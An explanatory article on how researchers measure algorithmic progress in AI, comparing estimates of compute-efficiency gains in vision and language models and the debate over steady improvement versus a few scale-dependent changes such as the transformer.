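# Bottlenecks and diminishing returns in AI algorithmic progress

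## What algorithmic progress is and how it is measured

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power. Developers can now match an older language model with a fraction of the computation it required, because both the design of the networks and the text they learn from have improved. Researchers disagree about whether the computation needed for a given result falls steadily from year to year or mostly in a few large steps, and about what limits the decline. Much of the disagreement stems from differences in how they measure it.

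### Training runs and scaling curves

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run sets their values. Software feeds the network text split into tokens (words or parts of words), and at each position the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

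Researchers measure computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a training run is its training compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

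The usual score for a training run is the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each true next token in text it had not seen. Lower is better, and a loss of 2 means that the model gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 7, on a geometric average. The other common measure is a benchmark score, usually the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that the model gets right. Benchmark scores are closer to what users want from a model, but they stop being informative once models approach full marks.

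Most measurements concern pretraining, the first, large training stage on general text. Post-training covers the later stages that shape behaviour and reasoning, such as further training on examples of good answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that developers publish too little about the compute they use for post-training for anyone to estimate a reliable trend there.

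When a developer keeps one method and uses it at many sizes, the loss falls along a regular curve:

loss = floor + a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. This formula is the method's scaling curve. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted it to small transformers (the transformer is the network design behind most current language models) and got a floor of 1.9, an a of 86.2 and an α of 0.093. With these values, the loss is 4.7 at 10^16 FLOP and about 4.2 at ten times that compute. Each tenfold increase removes about 19% of the remaining loss above the floor, so each reduction is smaller than the last and takes ten times as much compute.

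The floor, or irreducible loss, is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It exists because text is partly unpredictable. After "she opened the", even a perfect model could only assign probabilities to the next word. The floor should depend on the dataset and be the same for every model tested on it. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by fitting. Gundlach and colleagues list fitted values from several groups, ranging from about 1.7 to 2.0. Ho and colleagues left it out of most of their models because their data gave a poor estimate of it and including it made little practical difference to the rates they calculated.

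The loss above its floor forms a straight line with slope −α when plotted against compute with both axes logarithmic. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of that shift measures algorithmic progress.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Suppose an old method needed 10^22 FLOP to reach a benchmark score, and a new method needs 2 × 10^21. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old result.

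Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named the quantity and gave a procedure for it:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C and without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the second result.
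4. Divide C′ by C.

This measures how much more compute the old method would need to match the new one, whereas the example above measured how much compute the new one saves. The two results agree only if the gain is the same at every scale, which is disputed.

In the simple case, where old and new method share a floor and an α and differ only in a, the gain follows from the formula. Setting the two losses equal gives

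gain = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α)

With α at 0.093, a new method whose a is 5% lower has a gain of about 1.7. A small reduction in loss can therefore save a lot of compute. But a small error in the measured loss also causes a large error in the gain, so a gain reported to two significant figures may be less precise than it looks.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method, called the reference algorithm. A run of 10^22 FLOP with the new method in the example has an effective compute of 5 × 10^22 FLOP relative to the old one. If compute budgets triple and methods become twice as efficient in a year, effective compute grows sixfold. The figure is meaningless without the reference algorithm, which publications do not always state prominently. Hernandez and Brown (2020) used an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic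 Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined scaling up the models of 2012 to match those of 2018, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, but no cleverer ideas, and asked how much less efficient that would have been.

Researchers often give the speed of progress as a halving time: the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. (The doubling time of effective compute, with budgets held constant, is the same number.) For a halving time of T months the yearly factor is 2^(12/T). Eight months gives 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times a year. In the other direction, a yearly factor of 10 corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 months. Small differences compound quickly:

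| Halving time | Factor per year | Factor over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 1.7 | 13 |
| 12 months | 2 | 32 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 181 |
| 6 months | 4 | 1,024 |
| 4 months | 8 | 32,768 |

### Observational measurement

Researchers can measure these quantities in two ways. The observational method uses models that developers have already released. Researchers collect each model's training compute, release date and some measure of its ability, then look for a trend.

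The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to take models within a narrow band of ability and track how fast their training compute declines over time. Few models fall in any one band, so the estimated rate can be extreme. Epoch AI cites GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or more than 200 million. Epoch AI sensibly treats such results as outliers, but they show how little data some of these trend estimates rest on.

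The more elaborate version fits a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the amount of data D:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the floor again. If a developer splits a budget optimally between N and D, the formula reduces to the one-term curve, with an exponent of αβ / (α + β). They then let parameters and data count for exponentially more over time and estimated how fast this happened. If the need for parameters and the need for data each halve every 16 months, the need for compute halves every 8 months, because the two rates add up. They collected more than 400 language models with results on a few old and widely used text collections, but only about 231 had all the information their statistical model required. They tried around 90 specifications and compared them by how well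 each predicted the results of language models it had not been fitted to.

Missing data is the most obvious weakness. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for one benchmark to compare models released many years apart. A harder problem to fix is that better methods and bigger budgets arrived together. If nearly every later model is both larger and better made, a regression has little data with which to separate the two effects, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Their model also treats software as equally good at every lab on a given date. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false, and it could bias the estimate in either direction. Released models do not show how untested combinations of size and technique would have performed, such as GPT-4 at ten times the size with the techniques of its day. Developers can also tune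 models to the tests, in which case part of the measured gain is improvement only at those tests.

### Experimental measurement

The alternative is to retrain old and new methods and compare them directly. Hernandez and Brown did this with well-known image classifiers. They trained a public re-implementation of each until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, and added up the FLOP this took.

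An ablation measures progress in finer detail by removing or reverting one component to see what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped out single components, such as the optimizer (the rule that updates the parameters). They tried several learning rates for each variant and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. In separate runs, they trained old and new designs at a range of sizes to compare scaling curves instead of results at a single size.

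In experiments, researchers know how much compute each run uses and can separate the effect of a method from the effect of the compute budget. However, the models tested have been small. The largest transformer in the scaling runs of Gundlach and colleagues had 29 million parameters. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes similar tests on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters, about a ninth of the size of the full 2019 model. It is unclear whether results at that size hold for models thousands of times larger. Researchers could check by retraining old designs at today's budgets, but each run would use as much compute as a new flagship model, and the resulting model would be obsolete.

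A second difficulty is that measured efficiency depends on how well a model is tuned. Hernandez and Brown found that smoothing the decline of the learning rate often raised a model's measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. Stopping their AlexNet baseline at 62 passes through the data instead of 90, with almost no loss of accuracy, would have lowered their headline gain by about a third. Old designs are especially likely to be poorly tuned, because few people still work on improving them. Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on how to scale the LSTM, the main network design for language before the transformer, and acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap they measured.

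Multiplying the gains that ablations measure for individual components can also overstate their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues did this, the product was well above the gain they measured for all the changes together. They explain the gap by comparing it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than the original Model T did because the parts no longer fit, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

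### What the efficiency number leaves out

Training efficiency is different from the efficiency of running a trained model. Hernandez and Brown measured the former because they cared more about which systems people could build than about what those systems cost to run. A technique can improve one and worsen the other. Asking a model to reason step by step before it answers requires no extra training, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that it can raise the compute per answer up to tenfold. Other improvements barely change the FLOP needed to train or run a model. FlashAttention, a way of organising one of the transformer's main calculations, speeds up training on the same chips without changing the number of operations. Measuring in dollars would capture that improvement, but it would also include savings from cheaper chips and cloud services.

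Most of the measures above track catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has, rather than progress toward new abilities. Hernandez and Brown argue that this probably misses the larger part of progress. No earlier system had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so a series that begins with AlexNet omits whatever compute AlexNet saved over its predecessors. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can instead make these measures overstate progress. It can greatly reduce the compute needed to match the larger model, which appears as a big gain in efficiency, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let a developer whose largest run was 10^25 FLOP surpass its existing capabilities with another 10^25. It also relies on the compute used to train the larger model, which researchers usually don't count.

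The term "algorithmic progress" is loose, because estimates of it often include gains from better data. If a newer model needs half as much text to reach the same loss, its developer may have found a method that learns more from each page, or may have chosen better pages. Ho and colleagues state that their approach cannot separate the two. Epoch AI prefers the term "software progress" for this reason. Experiments usually exclude gains from better data. Josephson and colleagues, for example, held the data fixed. Comparing datasets by loss is awkward anyway, because the loss depends on the text the model is predicting.

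Even careful measurement cannot capture some changes well in an efficiency number. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of people following instructions, mostly makes the model more useful to its users. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model further towards answers that people prefer. For the two techniques together, Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain in the thousands based on human judges' preferences, but no gain on many standard language benchmarks. Neither figure is a sensible summary of the improvement. A very high gain may also mean only that extra training compute does little for the task, so the old method would need an enormous amount of it to match the new one. The calculation can fail altogether for tools, because a bare language model cannot open a web page or run a program however long it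 is trained, so C′ in the procedure above has no value. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing tool-using systems with each other instead, though they found little data for doing so.

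## The view that efficiency grows at a fast, steady rate

Some researchers think the compute needed to match an old result falls exponentially, shrinking by about the same factor every year as many separate improvements combine. If a year's gain comes from dozens of advances by different groups, the failure of any one of them hardly matters, and next year's gain should be similar. Forecasters could then extend the trend as chip makers long extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

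Older fields of computing offer some precedent. Hernandez and Brown plot results on 1,892 mixed-integer problems (optimisation problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers). On fixed hardware, the speed of commercial software for solving them doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells such software designed the benchmark and did the analysis, so he had a reason to show large gains. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, cite a survey of 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 papers that found little or no improvement in around half of all families of algorithms. The others typically matched or beat Moore's law, at least on moderately sized problems.

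### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown made the first widely cited measurement of efficiency gains in neural networks by retraining image classifiers. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44, halving every 16 months. Moore's law would have cut the cost of the same computation by a factor of 11 over that period. They also measured how much of each gain came from needing fewer passes through the training images and how much came from using less compute per pass.

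| Network | Year | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from cheaper passes | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

These figures fit the steady view well. Each record-holder improved on the last by a factor of between 1.2 and 4.3, in different ways. GoogLeNet used more compute per pass than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes, while ShuffleNet used much less compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown credit several ideas, including sparser connections, better-chosen network sizes and automated searches for good designs. They did not measure how much each idea contributed, and one may have accounted for a large share. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training,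 and its inventors reported that it cut the compute needed to match an earlier network by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown could not get a ShuffleNet to learn without it.

The rate also varied between tasks. The compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger classifier, fell tenfold in about four years. That is a halving every 17 months, almost the same rate as for AlexNet. The compute needed to match a 2014 translation system fell by a factor of 61 in three years, or a halving every 6 months. The compute for the strategy game Dota fell fivefold in two months, but that was a single group rerunning its own project, and Hernandez and Brown warn against comparing it with the work of a whole field.

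Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that efficiency gains measured at one accuracy level represent progress across the field. New methods appear to save little compute when the target is easy, because old networks can reach it with only a little more, but nearly all of it when the target is hard, because old networks might need an almost unlimited amount. They estimate that Hernandez and Brown's rate could vary about tenfold depending on the target. The AlexNet and ResNet-50 results match closely, which is some evidence against this, but they cover only two targets.

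They instead fitted one statistical model to the accuracies that developers had published, building on an existing collection of 124 vision models. They left out later re-implementations, which can benefit unnoticed from newer software. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data. Each effective quantity rises with the physical amount and with the calendar year. Comparing these two effects shows how much extra compute would raise accuracy as much as one year of better methods. They estimated that compute requirements halved every 9 months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or fell by a factor of 2.5 per year (about 1.4 to 8). They found no clear improvement over time in how well networks used data.

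### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models and got the figure that most later discussion starts from, a halving about every 8 months. Their method has five steps:

1. They collected loss figures for three standard text collections, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, from about 200 papers and from their own tests of 25 models. In the main analysis they used at most three models from any one paper, because models from the same paper tend to share methods.
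2. They defined effective parameters as N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), where N is the actual number of parameters, Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year and g is the yearly rate of improvement. Effective data has the same form with its own rate, h.
3. They put these effective quantities into the scaling formula in place of N and D. Each text collection got its own constants A and B, since some text is harder to predict, but all three shared the exponents and the rates of improvement.
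4. They fitted the formula to the data. Its predictions explained about 91% of the variation in results that they had held back from the fit.
5. They converted the rates into halving times, ln 2 / g for parameters and ln 2 / h for data. These combine into a halving time for compute: 1/T_compute = 1/T_parameters + 1/T_data.

By their published coefficients, the need for parameters halves only about every 12 years, while the need for data halves about every 9 months. Together, these give a halving time for compute of about 8.7 months. Their reported figure, the median from repeated fits to resampled data, is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, compute efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 per year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 6.3.

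The split between parameters and data is much less reliable than the total. Neither rate was statistically distinguishable from zero on its own, and fits with a higher rate for one had a lower rate for the other. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, later wrote for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure could move most of the gain from data to parameters, while the total for compute stayed fairly stable.

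The total also changed little under other variations. Pooling the ten best-performing versions of the statistical model gave a halving time of 7.8 months, though with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Allowing for differences in how models split text into tokens gave 8.0 months. Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate without the formula, by tracking the compute of models that roughly matched three well-known ones. The halving times were 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, so the rate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the target.

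To test whether progress was steady, Ho and colleagues fitted models in which the rate changed once, trying the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the break in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but noted that they had too little data to detect a weaker one. They also estimated that the transformer provided a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7, which is about a fifth of the total gain over nine years on a logarithmic scale. If the most important invention of the period was worth less than two years of ordinary progress, many other improvements must have produced the rest.

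However, both results depend on assumptions. The transformer estimate uses a formula in which the transformer lowers the loss by a fixed proportion at every size, so its gain hardly changes with scale, from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2 at 10^25. Ho and colleagues also built a steady yearly rate into their preferred model. They tried versions in which the slopes of the scaling curves changed over time, and these predicted the held-back results almost as well. Their data therefore cannot rule out that a few changes whose benefits grow with scale produced much of the measured trend.

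Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold, or between 14 and 15 halvings of the compute needed. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain close to that size between any two models in their dataset. They point out that early researchers had no reason to train old designs with enormous amounts of compute, so most of the models needed for comparison don't exist. Even if the extrapolated figure is right, the gain from methods was smaller than the growth in training compute, which rose about a million-fold over the same years.

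They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in results between methods and scale, averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Scale accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and methods for 5 to 40%. Algorithmic progress can therefore be fast even if scale accounts for most of the improvement.

### Newer estimates

The text collections in the 2024 study are poor tests of recent models, whose developers care more about mathematics, code and reasoning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one ability scale. On this scale, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. They then related ability to training compute:

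ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability a model gains from more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods and data. They estimated k from models that one developer had trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so that differences in methods would not distort the estimate. Only three such families had enough data, all versions of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

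This figure is sensitive to k because the calculation divides by it. The three families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20. If b rises by 0.297 a year, a k of 0.12 implies a gain of about 12 times a year, and a k of 0.20 implies about 4.4 times. Each family also gave a somewhat different rise in b. Across the families, Ho, Denain and colleagues got central estimates of 4 to 20 times a year, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50.

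Other methods gave different rates from the same data. A simple regression of ability on compute and release date gave 20 times a year. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tracked the falling compute of models within narrow bands of ability, the median was about 10 times a year. Estimating k from all models at once lowered the rate to 2.7, or to 3.5 if they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones. They consider this approach biased downward, because the slope includes some of the gains from better methods that arrived along with more compute. Its advantage is that it uses far more models.

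Aaron Scher also tracked models within narrow bands of ability in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). Epoch AI lists his median estimate as 16× per year and his overall guess as 20× (80% interval of 2× to 200×), both well below the figure in his title.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different method, which implies slower algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year. They measured AI agents' ability by how long humans take to do the software tasks that the agents complete 50% of the time. In their model, this length depends on training compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve as developers use more compute for experiments. They acknowledge that the link between experiment compute and better algorithms is contestable.

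Anson Ho reviewed these estimates in his 2026 post for Epoch AI. His best guess was that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Unlike the 2024 figure, his guess covers post-training, where individual changes have been large. He cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were roughly 10 times as efficient on some science and mathematics benchmarks. He adds that his guess might change from day to day.

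| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, vision | Retraining to one accuracy level | 1.7 | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, vision | Statistical model of published results | 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language, 2024 | Statistical model of loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Model of task length | 3.5 | 2–40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Slope from LLaMA families | 6 | 1–50 across families |
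| The same, most capable models | Slope from all models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| The same, regression | Ability on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| The same, ability bands | Falling compute within a band | 10 | 2–400 across bands |
| Scher | Falling compute within a band | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The table's 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while the later ones include some gains from post-training. Measured ability has grown faster since 2024, so the rise in the central figures might also reflect faster progress in recent years, but the intervals are too wide to establish that.

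### Amodei's compute multipliers

People inside AI companies can see unpublished efficiency improvements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called them "compute multipliers" in a 2025 essay. A multiplier of 2 lets a developer get a coding result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2, and occasionally finds a very large one of about 10. He guessed that, in total, efficiency was growing about fourfold a year. Eight multipliers of 1.2 or two multipliers of 2 would be enough to produce that growth.

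This is probably the most direct testimony for a steady flow of many improvements, but it can't be verified because Amodei didn't list the multipliers. As a starting point, he cited a rate of 1.68x a year from a paper his team published in 2020. That rate matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, and Amodei thought the rate had probably risen a lot since then.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the guess of 4 probably counts some gains twice. He reasons that if Amodei's multipliers had accumulated over the roughly seven years Amodei has worked on transformer models, the total gain should be at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes finds nothing close to that in the core learning methods. He roughly estimates that those methods have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and a 2022 correction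 to how developers balance model size against data.

Byrnes suspects that much of the difference comes from engineering that keeps hardware busy. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% utilisation, meaning that training achieves 60% of their peak arithmetic speed. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and utilisation drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%, which they could fairly call a 1.5-fold improvement. But a forecaster who multiplies this by the growth in the company's chips would count the same gain twice, because the company has more chips but the same utilisation as before. He gives a similar example in which engineers adapt a training method to the lower-precision arithmetic of a new chip. Outside analysts would already count that saving as cheaper hardware.

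Just before offering his guess of 4, Amodei noted that the older figure of 1.68 left out "efficiency and hardware", so his number may include them. If it does, it may still be a fair description of falling costs, but it would be a mistake to use it as a measure of better algorithms and multiply it by growth in hardware.

Commenters on the essay raised several objections:

- Amodei gave 4 as the current rate, not as an average over seven years. Byrnes changed his wording in response, but he still thinks Amodei's description implies a total of 3,000 or more. Three of the very large multipliers alone would make 1,000.
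- Compute multipliers may include better data, as some readers had assumed. Byrnes allows for this but thinks it fits poorly with the examples that Amodei chose, which were changes to the model's design and to how it runs on hardware.
- Byrnes relied on experiments that covered only a handful of changes. One commenter listed more than a dozen others in recent open models and credited one of them, an optimizer called Muon, with a gain of about 2. Byrnes had already raised his estimate for core methods from a range of 3 to 5 up to 10 after comments on his first version.

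The same commenter gathered published utilisation figures for large training runs, which ranged from 30% in 2019 to 55% in 2024 with no strong trend. Engineers have worked hard to keep utilisation from falling as clusters grew, but it has less than doubled and can never exceed 100%. This supports Byrnes's point that utilisation gains cannot sustain an exponential trend. Byrnes, who writes that he has no experience of training language models, presents the double-counting charge as his best reading of a confusing passage. The charge is plausible, but only a breakdown of the multipliers could settle it.

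Byrnes also considers the cost of reproducing GPT-2's ability, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 with nanochat, a recent open project. This 600-fold fall in seven years, or a halving every 9 months, appears to support the exponential view. Byrnes suggests that it might combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning methods, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the gain without hardware is about 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year, and the largest part of it comes from data.

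### How well the estimates hold up

The recent estimates rest on very few models. Ho, Denain and colleagues had between 6 and 12 models in each band of ability, and they fitted the trend only to those that set a new record for low compute. The yearly gain was a factor of 2 in some bands and 400 in another. Epoch AI mentions an estimate of the same kind that gave a factor of 30,000 a year. Using the median reduces the influence of such cases, but it does not make the remaining bands much more informative.

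A second problem is that comparing GPT-5 with Grok 4 implies a gain of 5^12 a year. The difference in compute probably reflects the gap between OpenAI and xAI more than what the field learned in the month between the two releases. Most of the statistical models cannot represent such a gap because they assume that labs use equal methods.

Efficiency gaps between developers can be as large as years of measured progress. In the discussion of Byrnes's essay, a commenter compared scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage. Gopher, a 2021 model from Google DeepMind, used roughly a tenth as much compute as two 2023 model families to reach the same score. A trend line through the three would show efficiency getting worse. Byrnes thinks better training data, including far more books, could explain Gopher's advantage.

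The direction in which such gaps bias an estimate depends on the budgets of the developers with the best methods. A regression understates progress in methods if those developers have the largest budgets, because it attributes some of their progress to compute, and overstates it if their budgets tend to be smaller. Parker Whitfill has argued that the bias could be severe. By Anson Ho's account of the argument, the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the 2024 paper's estimate. For an exponential rate, that would lengthen a halving time of 8 months to 6 years, which is a gain of about 12% a year. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. The argument concerns how large the error could be and is not evidence that the error is that large, but the published confidence intervals do not allow for this possibility.

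Ho still thinks the evidence favours gains of several times a year, partly because different approaches support the same conclusion. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the language-model estimates draw on overlapping sets of released models, several share authors, and most share the assumption about equal methods. His better evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Using the relation between compute and scores among OpenAI's older models, Ho estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison uses only OpenAI models, so differences between companies don't affect it, but it covers only one benchmark and better data could account for much of the gain.

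Together with Hernandez and Brown's retraining experiments, this makes it hard to believe that the true rate of catch-up progress is as low as 12% a year. There is good evidence that the compute needed to match older models falls by a factor of at least about 2 each year, and a factor of 10 is possible, particularly if post-training is included. The evidence that this fall comes from a steady flow of many improvements is weaker. It is good for image classifiers up to 2019, where researchers can point to a series of modest steps. For language models, it depends mostly on Amodei's account and on statistical models that assume a constant rate.

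## The view that a few large changes account for most of the gain

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives tenfold a year as his best guess for how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. At that rate, GPT-2's methods would need about a million times as much compute to match those of DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' algorithms look fairly similar.

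A few changes may account for most of the gain, with benefits that grew as developers used more compute. Such changes are scale-dependent improvements, meaning their compute-equivalent gain varies with training compute. A scale-invariant improvement saves about the same factor of compute at every scale. If scale-dependent improvements dominate, measured efficiency can keep rising for years without new ideas, because larger compute budgets increase the gain from old ones.

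The main evidence comes from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Their first published results accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which they have since revised to 3,360-fold. The older figure still circulates, including in their abstract for a 2026 machine-learning conference.

### The LSTM and the transformer

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size. A transformer uses attention, a calculation that gives each position direct access to every earlier token. It can also process all the tokens of a training passage at once, which makes it faster on chips that do many calculations in parallel. A FLOP count doesn't measure that speed advantage, so any reduction in the FLOP needed is an additional gain.

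Gundlach and colleagues trained three designs on the same web text. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017. The "modern" transformer had the refinements that became standard after 2017, and the "retro" transformer reverted four of them: the activation function, the normalisation, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million.

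They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, since a setting that suits transformers could handicap an LSTM. At each of 11 sizes they tried eight learning rates in short runs and estimated the best one. They then fitted a curve for how the best rate changes with size and used it to set the rates for the full runs. Finally, they took the lowest loss that each design reached at each amount of compute, and fitted a scaling curve to the points from 10^16 FLOP upward. With the floor fixed at 1.9, the constants were:

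| Design | a | α |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |

The LSTM's loss falls more slowly than the modern transformer's as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The larger factor already seems to involve some extrapolation. By the published constants, an LSTM would need nearly 10^18 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM, with 20.5 million parameters and 40 training tokens per parameter, used only about 10^17 FLOP.

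The refinements made after 2017 had much less effect. The combined gain from all four was 1.33, less than the product of their separate gains, and they barely changed the slope. Moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer gave the largest separate gain, 1.87, while new learning-rate schedules gave less than 1.05. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, was 1.67 times as efficient as the older stochastic gradient descent, but the two slopes were almost the same.

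The LSTM may have been badly set up, although Gundlach and colleagues made some effort to improve it. They removed the 2017 recipe's random switching-off of connections during training, which lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They also tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse than one layer at every size. But they point out that researchers long considered stochastic gradient descent inherently inferior for transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap. A similar search might improve the LSTM's results.

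Some independent evidence supports a difference in slope. *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021) compared the two designs on speech and found an exponent of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, with LSTMs ahead at small sizes. This is the same pattern, but the gap is proportionally smaller. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite two studies that found little difference in how various designs, including an LSTM-transformer hybrid, improve with more data.

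LSTMs have also improved since. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM outperforms transformers at the same training compute, partly because it doesn't have to compare every token with every other. Gundlach and colleagues reasonably left out LSTM variants from after 2018, since they wanted to know how far the field had come from its old methods. But the redesign suggests that the transformer was not the only way to overcome the old LSTM's limits, and that researchers might eventually have found another way if nobody had invented the transformer.

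### Why the gain grows with compute

When two methods share a floor and an exponent, the gain from one to the other is constant. With different exponents, it isn't. Suppose the old method's loss is E + a₁C^(−α₁) and the new method's is E + a₂C^(−α₂). If the old method uses compute C, the new one needs some smaller amount C′ to match it:

a₁ × C^(−α₁) = a₂ × C′^(−α₂)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (a₂ / a₁)^(1/α₂) × C^(α₁/α₂)

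and dividing C by C′ gives the gain:

gain = (a₁ / a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)

If α₁ equals α₂, the last exponent is zero and the gain doesn't depend on compute. If the new method has the larger exponent, the gain grows without limit as compute rises. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the last exponent is 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28, so the gain almost doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold.

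Here C is the old method's compute. If C is instead the transformer's own compute, the exponent becomes α₂/α₁ − 1, or about 0.39, and the gain grows by a factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in compute. This version is more useful for estimating how much compute an actual transformer saved. By the same calculation, the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one grows by only about 10% for each tenfold increase.

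These exponents come from small models, but Gundlach and colleagues apply them to very large ones. They extend the curves to 10^23 FLOP, which Ho calls a heroic extrapolation and counts as five orders of magnitude beyond their largest experiments. The extrapolation is longer for the LSTM. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 10^25 FLOP to match a well-balanced transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, which is eight orders of magnitude more than they used to train their largest LSTM. The estimate is wrong if the LSTM's curve bends anywhere in that range.

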